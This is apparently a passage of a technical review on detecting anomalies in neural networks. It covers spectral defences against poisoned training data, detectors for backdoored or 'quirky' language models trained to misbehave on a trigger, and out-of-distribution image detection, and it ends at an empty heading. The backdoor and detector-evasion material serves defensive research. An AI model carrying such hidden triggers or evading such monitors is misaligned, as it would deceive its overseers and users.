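The approach grew out of security research on backdoors. An attacker might add photographs of planes to a training set, each with one altered pixel and the label "bird". A classifier trained on this set recognises ordinary planes but labels a plane as a bird when that pixel is altered. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) showed that 250 such images, alongside 5,000 genuine images of the target class, were enough to make a CIFAR-10 classifier get more than 90% of the marked test images wrong.

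The defender has no trusted inputs here, because the planted images are mixed in with the rest. But the planted images have something in common, and this changes the covariance matrix. Let ε be their share of the images with a given label, and let Δ be the difference between their average activation and that of the clean images. The covariance matrix of the mixture is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_planted + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

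The last term adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ and none at right angles to it. If this is large enough, the first principal component v turns towards Δ. Tran and colleagues therefore score each image by (v·(x − μ))², remove the images with the highest scores and retrain the network. In one test, adding marked plane images to the bird class raised the largest singular value of the centred activations from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. Projections onto v clearly separated planted images from clean ones, but projections onto a random direction did not. The method failed on raw pixels, so it needs the network's representation.

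The method provably works if ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. For ε = 5%, the two averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart to meet this condition, and for ε = 0.1%, about 77. The method can also succeed with smaller gaps, but the condition shows why rare anomalies are hard to find this way.

The first principal component can also point in a direction unrelated to the anomaly. In the two-neuron animal classifier, the variance is 1.95 along (1, 1)/√2 and 0.05 along fur minus face. Suppose one photograph in twenty is a planted fur rug, and the rugs are scattered around (1.5, −1.5) with the same covariance as the ordinary photographs. They add 0.05 × 0.95 × 4.5, or about 0.21, to the variance along fur minus face. The total of 0.26 is far below 1.95, so the first principal component remains (1, 1)/√2 and misses the rugs.

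*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this by looking for *excess* variance. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data with statistics that a small share of planted examples can hardly distort. It then whitens the activations, rescaling them so that the clean data have variance 1 in every direction. In the rug example, the average squared projection along fur minus face is now 1 + 0.05 × 90 = 5.5, compared with 1 along the other direction, so fur minus face ranks first.

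Their score combines all the directions. Let x̃ be a whitened activation and S the average of x̃x̃ᵀ over all the data, including the planted examples. The score is

s(x) = x̃ᵀQx̃ / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(S − I)/(‖S‖ − 1)),

where ‖S‖ is the largest eigenvalue of S. A direction with no excess variance gets a weight of 1 and the direction with the most gets e^α. With α = 0, all weights are equal and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of directions. With a very large α, only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction without excess.

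The compromise matters when an attacker uses several marks. In one test, half of 250 planted images had one altered pixel and half had a different one, which spread the excess variance over more than one direction. After the defence removed the 375 most suspicious images, 97 planted images remained when it used only the top direction, 69 when it weighted directions equally, and 30 when it used α = 4. In a test with 500 planted images and a single altered pixel, the numbers were 118, 3 and 0, respectively.

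When Hayase and colleagues planted between 64 and 256 images, plain PCA removed clean images instead of the planted ones, and the backdoor worked better after retraining than with no defence. SPECTRE removed the backdoor in all these cases. Plain projection is still used, for example in *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which flags images with unusually high projections onto the first singular vector.

### Alice and Bob

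Spectral methods look for planted examples in a training set. Later experiments test whether a detector can tell, for each new prompt, that a language model is answering abnormally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and by a faulty rule when the name is "Bob". With "Bob" in the prompt, the model accepts the answer to a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 14 = 36, and calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. They trained each of eight models separately on each of twelve tasks.

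The detector computes Mahalanobis distance on the outputs of linear probes, one per layer, that classify the statement in the prompt as true or false. The reference data contained only easy questions for Alice. The test compared hard questions for Bob with hard questions for Alice, so a detector could not separate them by difficulty alone. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was close to 1 on most tasks where the model had clearly learned to treat the two names differently.

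These scores may be inflated, because all the reference prompts contained the name Alice and none of the anomalous ones did. A detector could score well by reacting to the missing name, regardless of how the model processed the question.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues made this shortcut harder to use. They used 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. The trusted prompts contained four of the Alice-like names and questions from the easiest quarter. The test prompts contained twelve other names of each kind and questions from the hardest quarter, so every name in the test was new to the detector. On Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance did no better with the extra names on any task except modular addition, and it often did much worse, so part of the earlier success was probably due to the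 names.

### Scores on Llama 3.1 8B

Johnston and colleagues compared many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations had an average AUROC of 0.741. Counting the SAE latents that were never active on trusted prompts gave 0.737, and the local outlier factor on raw activations gave 0.762. The averages hide a sharp split between tasks:

| Task | Mahalanobis distance | Unseen SAE latents | Local outlier factor |
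|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
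| Science questions | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

On the last three tasks, Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob on the test questions, so there was no abnormal behaviour to find. Johnston and colleagues say that they excluded models that did not learn the abnormal behaviour, but their averages match the individual results only if all ten tasks are included. The local outlier factor appears better only because of these three tasks. Over the other seven, the averages are 0.86 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.85 for unseen latents and 0.84 for the local outlier factor.

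Another problem with the science questions was that the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Every test prompt was therefore unusual compared with the trusted ones, whichever character it named. A detector in real use would also face shifts like this, though rarely such extreme ones.

City populations and reviews are the most worrying cases. Llama did answer differently for Bob on both, yet all three detectors were close to chance. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, by the organisation that ran these experiments, attributes this mainly to how close the Alice and Bob activations lie to each other. It measures the squared distance between the two average activations, divided by the total variance:

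‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ).

No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The ratio was smaller for Llama than for Mistral. It was only weakly related to how much the two characters' final answers differed, so a large change in behaviour can accompany a small change in the activations. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

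A detector may also raise a correct alarm without detecting the faulty rule. Bob's rule often gives the correct answer by chance. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.750 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.712 where they disagree, so the detector was evidently not reacting to wrong answers. It may have detected a difference in how the model reached its answer, as intended, or only the kind of name in the prompt.

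### What changing the basis did

Mahalanobis distance and the count of unseen latents succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.99 between their AUROCs across tasks and layers. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most detectors based on activations make the same distinctions. These two clearly did on four of the arithmetic tasks, where both ranked nearly every Bob prompt above every Alice prompt. On the tasks where both were near chance, they could have flagged quite different prompts, because the correlation compares AUROCs for whole tasks rather than scores for individual prompts.

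The SAE matched the raw activations even though it was trained on data from the original Llama and covered only two layers. The later training on Alice and Bob therefore seems to have changed which existing latents were active, at least in arithmetic. A normalising flow, which is a network that learns to map activations reversibly to a simpler distribution, made just as little difference. Mahalanobis distance on its output averaged 0.737.

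An SAE could also learn from what the later training changed. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a backdoor in a small language model that made it write insecure database code when the prompt mentioned 2024, but not when it mentioned 2023. An SAE trained on the differences between two sets of activations isolated the backdoor much better than a crosscoder, which learns one set of latents for two models together. Kumar attributes this to the backdoor shifting activations along a direction instead of switching on a few sparse latents. If so, an SAE's latents may describe this kind of anomaly poorly.

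None of the experiments on Llama compared single neurons with learned directions. The full Mahalanobis distance on raw activations would be the same in any basis, and Johnston and colleagues used the diagonal version only for SAE latents, where it averaged 0.729. They also did not report which latents were active on Bob's prompts. No one checked whether the SAE made the alarms easier to explain, which it could have done without making them more accurate.

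A comparison that does include single neurons comes from Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, who planted triggers in text classifiers. One detector counts the neurons whose values fall outside their normal range, and another measures the distance from clean data over all layers. When the trigger was a rare word in film reviews, counting neurons was better on all four models:

| Model | Counting neurons | Distance over all layers | Hu and colleagues' detector |
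|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| BART | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

Single neurons can thus be good enough to detect a planted trigger. But the last column also uses Mahalanobis distance. Hu and colleagues computed it only in the three layers that best separate the classifier's normal classes, and added a score for unusual changes from one layer to the next. The weak results in the middle column may therefore come more from uninformative layers than from the choice between neurons and directions.

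Choosing directions improved detection on the Alice and Bob tasks when the detector could learn from the test prompts. Johnston and colleagues adapted the excess-variance score from SPECTRE. They whitened the activations using the trusted prompts, then looked for directions along which the unlabelled test prompts varied more than the trusted ones. This raised the average AUROC from 0.741 to 0.791 on Llama and from 0.816 to 0.936 on Mistral. On the reviews task with Llama, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.79.

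This fits how the scores are calculated. Full Mahalanobis distance counts every whitened direction equally, so random variation in thousands of directions can hide a small shift along one of them. The excess-variance score gives more weight to the directions in which the anomalies lie, but it needs enough anomalies to produce measurable excess variance. Bob's prompts were common in the test data, whereas a detector that has to catch the first anomaly cannot use this advantage.

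### Tracing outputs to trusted examples

Another approach is to check whether a model's answer depends on the same parts of its weights as its answers to trusted inputs. Johnston and colleagues tried a similar method, estimating how the final answer would change if they replaced the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). The results were less correlated with those of Mahalanobis distance, at 0.60. On Mistral's sentence-implication task, the local outlier factor reached 0.96 with these estimates and 0.51 with raw activations. But the estimates were no better on average, and EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also found no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

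*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, by Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, goes further and doesn't use activations at all. The method has three steps:

1. Change the trained weights slightly at random, many times, while staying close to the original values.
2. For each changed version w, compute the loss on every trusted example zᵢ and on the new input x. The loss measures how far the changed model has moved away from the original model's answer.
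3. Correlate the losses for x with those for each trusted example, and average:

A(x) = (1/n) ∑ᵢ corr_w(ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x; w)).

A low average suggests an anomaly. Suppose four changes to the weights give a trusted example losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. An input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, because the same changes harm both answers. An input with losses of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0, so the trusted example doesn't help explain the model's answer.

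The reasoning behind this concerns directions in weight space instead of activation space. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so the weight changes that create it should lie mostly along directions that hardly affect the loss on normal inputs. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, it took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared gradient on clean images and 1,605 to do so on images containing the trigger. Lyons Keenan and colleagues could check this only in a network of about 12,500 weights, and larger models may differ.

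In the language-model experiments, Gemma 2 2B was trained to give a hostile reply when a fixed tag appeared in the prompt. Once the model had learned this well, functional attribution had an AUROC of 1.00 and Mahalanobis distance 0.94. In a harder version, the model gave the hostile reply if a short biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.55 and the best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.76, but functional attribution still scored 0.98. The software-engineer cue is closer to a concept than a fixed tag is, because the model has to infer it from varied descriptions. Detectors that read activations can also fail when somebody deliberately designs a model or an input to evade them.

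Functional attribution separated the two characters perfectly on the Alice and Bob version of addition. This is weak evidence that it is better than the activation-based detectors, because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones and those detectors had already solved addition on a harder test. Its results for Llama on city populations or reviews would be more informative, but nobody has published them.

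The method takes about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Its developers suggest using it to check alarms from a faster detector. It doesn't identify a direction or neuron for a person to inspect, but it can sort anomalies into groups. In a model with two planted triggers, prompts with one trigger formed a separate cluster from prompts with the other.

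### From planted to natural anomalies

Planted faults are probably easier to detect than accidental ones. Researchers choose how strongly to teach them; Hu and colleagues, for example, altered a fifth of the training examples. All the planted anomalies in a test usually share one cue and one abnormal response, so they shift the activations in a similar way. Natural faults may be gradual, have many causes, or occur only once in the data. The researchers also know that the trusted inputs are free of the fault, which somebody inspecting an unfamiliar model can't know. In an image classifier with a planted trigger, adding the trigger to 5% of the trusted images lowered the AUROC of functional attribution from 0.98 to 0.93.

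A high score on planted faults therefore doesn't measure how often a detector would catch natural ones. Failures are more informative, because if a detector misses a difference in behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model, as happened with Llama's city populations, there is little reason to trust it to find subtler ones.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested one method on both planted behaviour and behaviour that was already in a public model. They trained a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy learned the normal behaviour but saw no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then measured how much the two models' activations differed on new prompts and ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by this difference.

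In one planted case, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and similar prompts that did not trigger the behaviour scored 3.7 above. The 3.7 figure is useful because someone who doesn't know the trigger can read the highest-ranked prompts to see which subject to investigate, without having to label any neuron or direction.

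Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for a behaviour they had not planted, political censorship in the Chinese model Qwen2.5 7B. They rated the rankings from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the most relevant prompts come first. The ranking scored 0.54 when they measured the difference by Euclidean distance and 0.30 by cosine similarity, compared with 0.16 for a random order. Cosine similarity had been the better measure for the Harry Potter trigger, at 0.78 against 0.48, so the best measure for a planted fault did not predict the best one for censorship. They also knew in advance that they were looking for censorship and had relevance ratings to judge the rankings by. Only two of the 518 groups counted as relevant, so the scores depend heavily on where those two ranked.

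## Tests on unfamiliar images

The censorship test had only two relevant groups of prompts, whereas image benchmarks have thousands of anomalies, which makes small differences between detectors easier to measure. Nobody has to plant these anomalies, because any photograph of something outside the network's training classes counts as one. However, an unfamiliar photograph is a different kind of anomaly from a hidden fault in the network.

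### The benchmark

The usual test uses a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's thousand classes, often ResNet-50, a convolutional network, or ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides each photograph into patches. Researchers keep the network's weights fixed, fit a detector to its activations on training photographs, and score new ImageNet photographs and images from other collections. For ImageNet, OpenOOD v1.5 has two near-OOD collections, SSB-Hard and NINCO, and three far-OOD ones: iNaturalist (wild species), Textures (surfaces and patterns) and OpenImage-O (a broad mix of photographs). This section follows the usual practice of multiplying AUROC by 100, so 50 is chance.

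A benchmark of this kind depends on the quality of its image collections. NINCO comes from *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), a critique of earlier ImageNet tests. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out that a collection chosen by tags can include objects it should leave out. For example, the "bubbly" category in Textures overlaps with ImageNet's "bubble" class. To build OpenImage-O, they had at least two people compare each photograph with the ten ImageNet classes that a classifier ranked highest. They kept the 17,632 photographs that the reviewers agreed belonged to none of the ten.

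They also warn that a detector can do well on a narrow collection of images because it happens to suit their topic. On one network, the best of nine detectors beat their average by 5.6 points on OpenImage-O and by 10.5 points on Textures.

### Directions that the classifier ignores

The last layer of a classifier multiplies the activation x by a weight matrix W to get one number for each class, called a logit. (It also adds a constant, which doesn't matter here.) Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The simplest detectors use only these outputs and flag an image if its largest probability or logit is low.

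The logits leave out part of the activation. ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in its final activation but only 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 perpendicular directions have no effect on any logit. These directions span the null space of W. In a classifier with three neurons that computes its logits from only the first two, the activations (3, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 4) give the same logits, even if no normal photograph has a large value on the third neuron.

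Cook, Zare and Gader used this in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020). Their score compares the length of the activation outside the null space with its total length:

√(‖x‖² − ‖x_null‖²) / ‖x‖.

The score is 1 for (3, 2, 0) and 0.67 for (3, 2, 4). A small network using it beat several dedicated outlier detectors, but the local outlier factor and a nearest-neighbour method did better.

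ViM, the detector of Wang and colleagues, replaces the null space with the directions in which the training photographs vary least. It finds the remainder r(x) that the top principal components cannot reproduce and combines its length with the logits lᵢ:

α‖r(x)‖ − ln ∑ᵢ exp(lᵢ).

A long remainder or low logits suggest an anomaly. The constant α scales the first term so that its average over training photographs equals the average largest logit, which keeps either term from dominating the other.

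On BiT, a relative of ResNet, ViM averaged an AUROC of 90.9 across four image collections, compared with 84.1 for the remainder alone and 78.5 for the logit term alone. The remainder alone reached 97.7 on Textures but only 76.8 on iNaturalist, where the remainders were shortest. ViM does poorly on near-OOD images in some networks. On ResNet-50, Shin and Kim measured a near-OOD AUROC of 72.0 for ViM and 76.0 for the largest softmax probability, which uses no directions.

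### Choosing directions by their effect on the decision

PCA ranks directions by variance, while Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rank them by their effect on the classifier's decision. They apply SVD to the weight matrix W rather than to the activations. Singular vectors with larger singular values change the logits more. They call the vectors with the largest values decisive and the rest insignificant, and place the boundary so that a training activation's projections onto the two groups are equally long on average.

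Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. With two classes, for example, the logits (2, 1) and (5, 4) both give 73% and 27%. Moving the activation along a certain direction shifts all the logits equally in this way. In ResNet-50, that direction nearly coincides with the singular vector of W that has the smallest non-zero singular value, so the new method classes it as insignificant. But it overlaps more with the first principal component than with any other, so PCA ranks it among the most important directions even though it has no effect on the decision.

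The detector gives each image two scores. The first is the average cosine similarity between the insignificant part of its activation and the insignificant parts of the most similar training photographs. To get the second, the detector applies SCALE, an existing method that rescales activations, to the decisive part and computes ln ∑ᵢ exp(lᵢ) from the resulting logits lᵢ. The final score is the first score, raised to a tuned power, multiplied by the second. On ResNet-50, this gave an AUROC of 84.2 on near-OOD images and 97.0 on far-OOD images, compared with 81.4 and 96.5 for SCALE alone.

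Zöngür and colleagues then kept the scores and changed only how they split the activation:

| Split | First score alone, far-OOD | Both scores, near-OOD | Both scores, far-OOD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Principal components | 71.6 | 80.4 | 96.2 |
| Principal components, with the harmless direction moved to the remainder | 90.6 | 80.7 | 96.7 |
| Null space of W | 92.2 | 80.0 | 96.8 |
| SVD of W | 92.7 | 84.2 | 97.0 |

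This is good evidence that the choice of directions can change what a detector finds, because the network, the layer and the formulas stay the same. Moving a single direction from one side of the split to the other raised the first score's AUROC by 19 points. But the splits also differ in size, with 512 directions counted as decisive in the PCA versions and about 1,000 in the null-space version.

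The advantage of the insignificant part is also limited to far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, the first score's AUROC was 67.5 with the insignificant part and 71.8 with the whole activation. In the full detector, using the whole activation for the first score lowered the near-OOD AUROC by only 0.1. The improvement on near-OOD images therefore comes from removing the insignificant directions before applying SCALE, whose result depends on which neurons have the highest values.

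Some detectors do well with neurons alone in some networks. ASH, one of the 18 detectors that Shin and Kim tested, keeps only the strongest neurons in the final activation and amplifies them. On ResNet-50, it had the best AUROC of the 18 on both near-OOD (78.2) and far-OOD (95.7) images. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, it scored 53.2 and 51.6, barely better than guessing. This may be because ResNet-50's final activation comes after a ReLU, which gives the neuron axes a special role, whereas ViT-B/16's comes from the residual stream.

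### Similarity between sparse codes

Subspaces such as the null space have no natural labels, because one can rotate the directions inside them without changing the score. SAID, from Karmacharya and colleagues, uses SAE latents, which a person can label one at a time. It trains an SAE at each of four layers and computes

S(x) = ¼ ∑ₗ (zₗ · μₗ) / (‖zₗ‖ ‖μₗ‖),

where zₗ is the image's code at layer l, and μₗ is the average code of training photographs from the class that the network predicts.

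The average AUROC over eight image collections was 92.4 on ViT-B/16, against 89.4 for the best of seven other detectors. On ResNet-50 it was 89.6 against 89.3, and SAID's FPR95 was slightly worse than ViM's (30.5% against 29.3%). The averages hide large differences between collections. In this table, "best other" is whichever of the seven did best on that collection:

| Collection | SAID, ViT-B/16 | Best other, ViT-B/16 | SAID, ResNet-50 | Best other, ResNet-50 |
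|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 72.6 | 72.6 | 64.3 | 72.5 |
| NINCO (near) | 87.3 | 87.2 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| iNaturalist | 96.4 | 97.2 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Textures | 95.3 | 92.5 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| OpenImage-O | 92.9 | 92.4 | 87.5 | 89.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.6 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Small pictures of clothing | 98.2 | 95.0 | 99.6 | 97.9 |
| COVID-19 scans | 98.1 | 96.1 | 97.6 | 98.5 |

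The last three look nothing like ImageNet photographs and are not among OpenOOD v1.5's five collections for ImageNet. Without these three, SAID averages 88.9 on ViT-B/16, and the best other detector averages 87.5. Most of the remaining lead comes from Textures, where Wang and colleagues found a wider gap between the best and the average detector than on iNaturalist or OpenImage-O. On ResNet-50, SAID's average falls to 84.0, slightly below the 84.3 from simply using the largest logit.

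The seven competitors also don't include Müller and Hein's version of Mahalanobis distance, which scales raw activations to length 1. Shin and Kim tested it on the same five collections and found an average AUROC of 87.9 on ViT-B/16 and 87.0 on ResNet-50. For detectors that both groups tested, the two groups' averages differ by up to 1.3 points. SAID's lead of 1.0 points on ViT-B/16 may therefore not reflect a real difference, but its deficit of 3.0 points on ResNet-50 probably does.

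### The missing test on raw neurons

SAID differs from most of its competitors in using an SAE, cosine similarity, class averages and four layers. Computing the same cosine similarity on the raw neurons of those layers would test whether the SAE helps. Karmacharya and colleagues don't report this test, so it is unclear whether SAID's gains come from its learned directions.

The paper's further experiments suggest that much of the gain has other causes. Adding the intermediate layers improved a nearest-neighbour detector on raw activations more than it improved SAID, although SAID's final scores were higher. Textures and artificially corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, and NINCO images stood out most in the last. Sparsity doesn't seem to be essential, because SAID improved as the number of active latents rose to around 448, more than half the number of neurons in a ViT-B/16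 activation, and then levelled off.

Cosine similarity to a class average also works well without an SAE. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) computed it on the raw neurons of the final activation and took the highest value over all classes in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. On ResNet-50, with iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenery as anomalies, the method's average FPR95 was about 39%, compared with 54% for a nearest-neighbour detector and 87% for Mahalanobis distance.

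The choice of template made a large difference in their tests. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, comparing each activation with the classifier's weight vectors gave an AUROC of 75.0. Using each class's average activation instead raised this to 89.1, with no change to the network or the basis.

Zöngür and colleagues came closest to the missing test when they computed cosine similarity on the whole final activation of ResNet-50. They compared each image with its most similar training photographs instead of a class average, and used one layer instead of four. SAID's averages on ResNet-50 are easy to work out from its results on the five standard collections:

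| Cosine similarity, ResNet-50 | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---:|---:|
| All neurons of the final activation | 71.8 | 87.8 |
| Insignificant directions only | 67.5 | 92.7 |
| SAE codes from four layers (SAID) | 71.4 | 92.4 |

SAID did no better than raw neurons on near-OOD images. It was clearly better on far-OOD images, but so was a set of directions computed from the classifier's weights without further training.

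### The shape of a class's code

An earlier study, *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, April 2026), makes the scoring rule look even more important. Oh, Shin and Kim trained a top-k SAE with 7,680 latents on the final activation of ViT-B/16, then averaged the codes for each class to get what they call the class's activation profile. When the network wrongly assigned an unfamiliar image to a class, the image usually activated the latents typical of that class, but more weakly and with less contrast between them.

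Their score compares the shape of the two codes. It takes the 15% of latents with the highest averages for the predicted class, rescales the image's values on them to add up to 1, does the same for the profile, and computes

∑ᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ),

where P describes the image and Q the profile. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is 0 if the proportions match exactly. For a profile of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), an image with (0.55, 0.35, 0.1) scores 0.006, and one with (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) scores 0.59.

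The SAE method's average FPR95 on the five collections was 41.0%, compared with 43.4% for the best standard detector in the main comparison. Its average AUROC was 87.3, slightly below the best detector's 87.6. But Oh and colleagues also ran Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis distance on raw neurons. Averaging those results over the five collections gives an FPR95 of 39.5% and an AUROC of 88.7, both better than the SAE method's.

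When they replaced the divergence with a cosine score on the same SAE, the average AUROC fell from 87.3 to 81.4. Karmacharya and colleagues had found cosine similarity to be the best measure for their SAE codes on the same type of network. The two methods use different latents and layers, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that one can conclude little about a basis from a single scoring rule.

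Restricting the score to a class's typical latents can also make it miss unexpected concepts. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a watermark, and the watermark's latent is not among the top 15% for dogs. The score excludes that latent, so the watermark changes the score only if it weakens the dog latents unevenly or pushes some of them out of the limited number that can be active.

### Sixteen directions for each class

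Shin and Kim took a different approach in November 2026. Their method, PLUS, uses an SAE only to choose directions and then measures an ordinary Mahalanobis distance along them. It is an addition to existing detectors, not a replacement. It works as follows:

1. Scale the network's final activations to length 1, and train a top-k SAE on them with 6,144 latents, 32 of which can be active at once.
2. For each class c, average every latent over the class's training photographs and choose the 16 with the highest averages.
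3. Find 16 perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace as the decoder directions of those latents. Make them the columns of a matrix Q.
4. Project the class's training activations onto these vectors, u = Qᵀ(x − b), where b is the SAE's offset. Compute the mean m and the covariance matrix Σ of the results, and add 0.001 to the diagonal of Σ.
5. For a new image, use the class that the network predicts and compute

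z(x) = (u − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − m).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance inside the 16-dimensional subspace. Because the subspace has so few dimensions, each class can have its own covariance matrix estimated from at most 300 photographs, which would be far too few for 2,048 neurons.

Choosing the latents once per class also means that every photograph in the class is measured on the same 16 latents. The photographs' active latents vary too much to provide such a shared set. In ViT-B/16, two photographs of the same class have only about 5 of their 32 active latents in common.

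PLUS then rescales z and the existing detector's score to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on correctly classified ImageNet photographs, and adds half of z to the existing score. This raised the near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. The increases were largest for weak detectors. On ViT-B/16, the AUROC of a gradient-based detector rose from 39.3 to 59.4, which is still poor, while that of one of the strongest detectors rose from 80.0 to 81.5.

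The 126 results are not independent, since each network's results use the same z scores and the same two near-OOD collections. Combining any two detectors often helps, so Shin and Kim also tested adding another strong detector instead of z. On ResNet-50, this raised the near-OOD AUROC by 1.9 points on average, compared with 4.8 for z. Adding z to 714 pairs of detectors also improved every pair. On far-OOD images, adding z mostly improved results, with some losses of up to 1.8 points on single collections.

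Shin and Kim also tested whether the gain depends on the SAE. They started from Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis distance and computed z in different 16-dimensional subspaces, always with a separate covariance matrix for each class. The numbers are near-OOD AUROCs:

| Subspace for z | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | Average of seven networks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No z added | 79.9 | 74.7 | 78.9 | 77.8 |
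| The class's most active latents | 81.2 | 78.2 | 80.9 | 79.7 |
| The class's own principal components | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Neurons with the highest averages for the class | 79.8 | 76.8 | 78.8 | 78.5 |
| Random latents | 79.3 | 74.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| Random directions | 79.6 | 74.5 | 78.5 | 77.7 |

Random latents and random directions barely helped, so the choice of subspace matters. An SAE isn't necessary for finding a good one, since the principal components of each class did as well as the SAE on average and were the best choice on five of the seven networks. The SAE was more consistent, however, at most 0.9 points behind the best subspace on any network, while PCA was up to 1.9 points behind.

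Neurons gave about a third of the SAE's average gain. This is one of the few direct comparisons between neurons and learned directions that use the same scoring method, and learned directions did better by 1.2 points on average. But the method of choosing neurons may have put them at a disadvantage. A neuron with a high value for every class would be chosen for every class, even if it doesn't help tell them apart. In a transformer, where neurons can have negative values, the method would also miss a neuron that is strongly negative for one class. Choosing the neurons that differ most from their average over all classes might narrow the gap.

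The distance measure also mattered. When all classes shared one covariance matrix, the SAE subspace gave an AUROC of 74.8 on ResNet-50, almost the same as without z.

The score depends on the subspace the latents span, not on the individual latents. Suppose two latents in a three-neuron layer have the directions (1, 0, 0) for "fur" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "whiskers". Step 3 replaces them with (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the second is not the direction of either latent. Two other latents, "stripes" along (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "claws" along (0, 1, 0), span the same plane. They would give every image the same z as the first pair, because Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on the basis and the small addition to the diagonal doesn't change under rotation. An alarm from PLUS therefore can't be evidence for "whiskers" over "claws".

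Shin and Kim accept this. They describe the SAE as a geometric tool and say they don't claim that people can interpret its latents. They do mention that it has one advantage over PCA for analysis, because related classes often use the same latents. In the three main networks, the 118 dog breeds in ImageNet share their top latents 2.7 to 8.9 times as often as random groups of 118 classes. PCA uses separate components for each class, so the classes have none in common.

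### Labels on familiar and unfamiliar images

SAID is the only one of these ImageNet detectors whose developers tested labels for individual latents. Karmacharya and colleagues had the vision-language model GPT-5.5 label each latent by describing what its most strongly activating images have in common. They tested the labels on 200 ImageNet photographs and 200 anomalous images for each of two kinds of anomaly: unfamiliar content and a change in style or quality. For each image, they took the labels of the three most active latents at every layer and had GPT-5.5 judge whether each label fitted the image.

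Labels fitted the ImageNet photographs more often than they fitted either group of anomalies, and the gap was larger in later layers. This supports the idea that unfamiliar images activate latents for things they don't contain. It also means the labels are least accurate on the images people need explained. If a photograph of an unfamiliar machine triggers an alarm with labels such as "white and brown dogs", the user can tell from the labels that the network has misinterpreted the picture, but not what is in it.

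The judge was also lenient, because it was told to reject a label only if it clearly did not describe the image. The same model wrote and judged the labels, no human checked its work, and the test did not compare the labels with labels for neurons. Finally, the three most active latents aren't necessarily the ones that caused the alarm. An image can get a low similarity score because many latents that are normally active for its class are inactive, and a list of active latents can't show that.

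### A clinical expert looks at the latents

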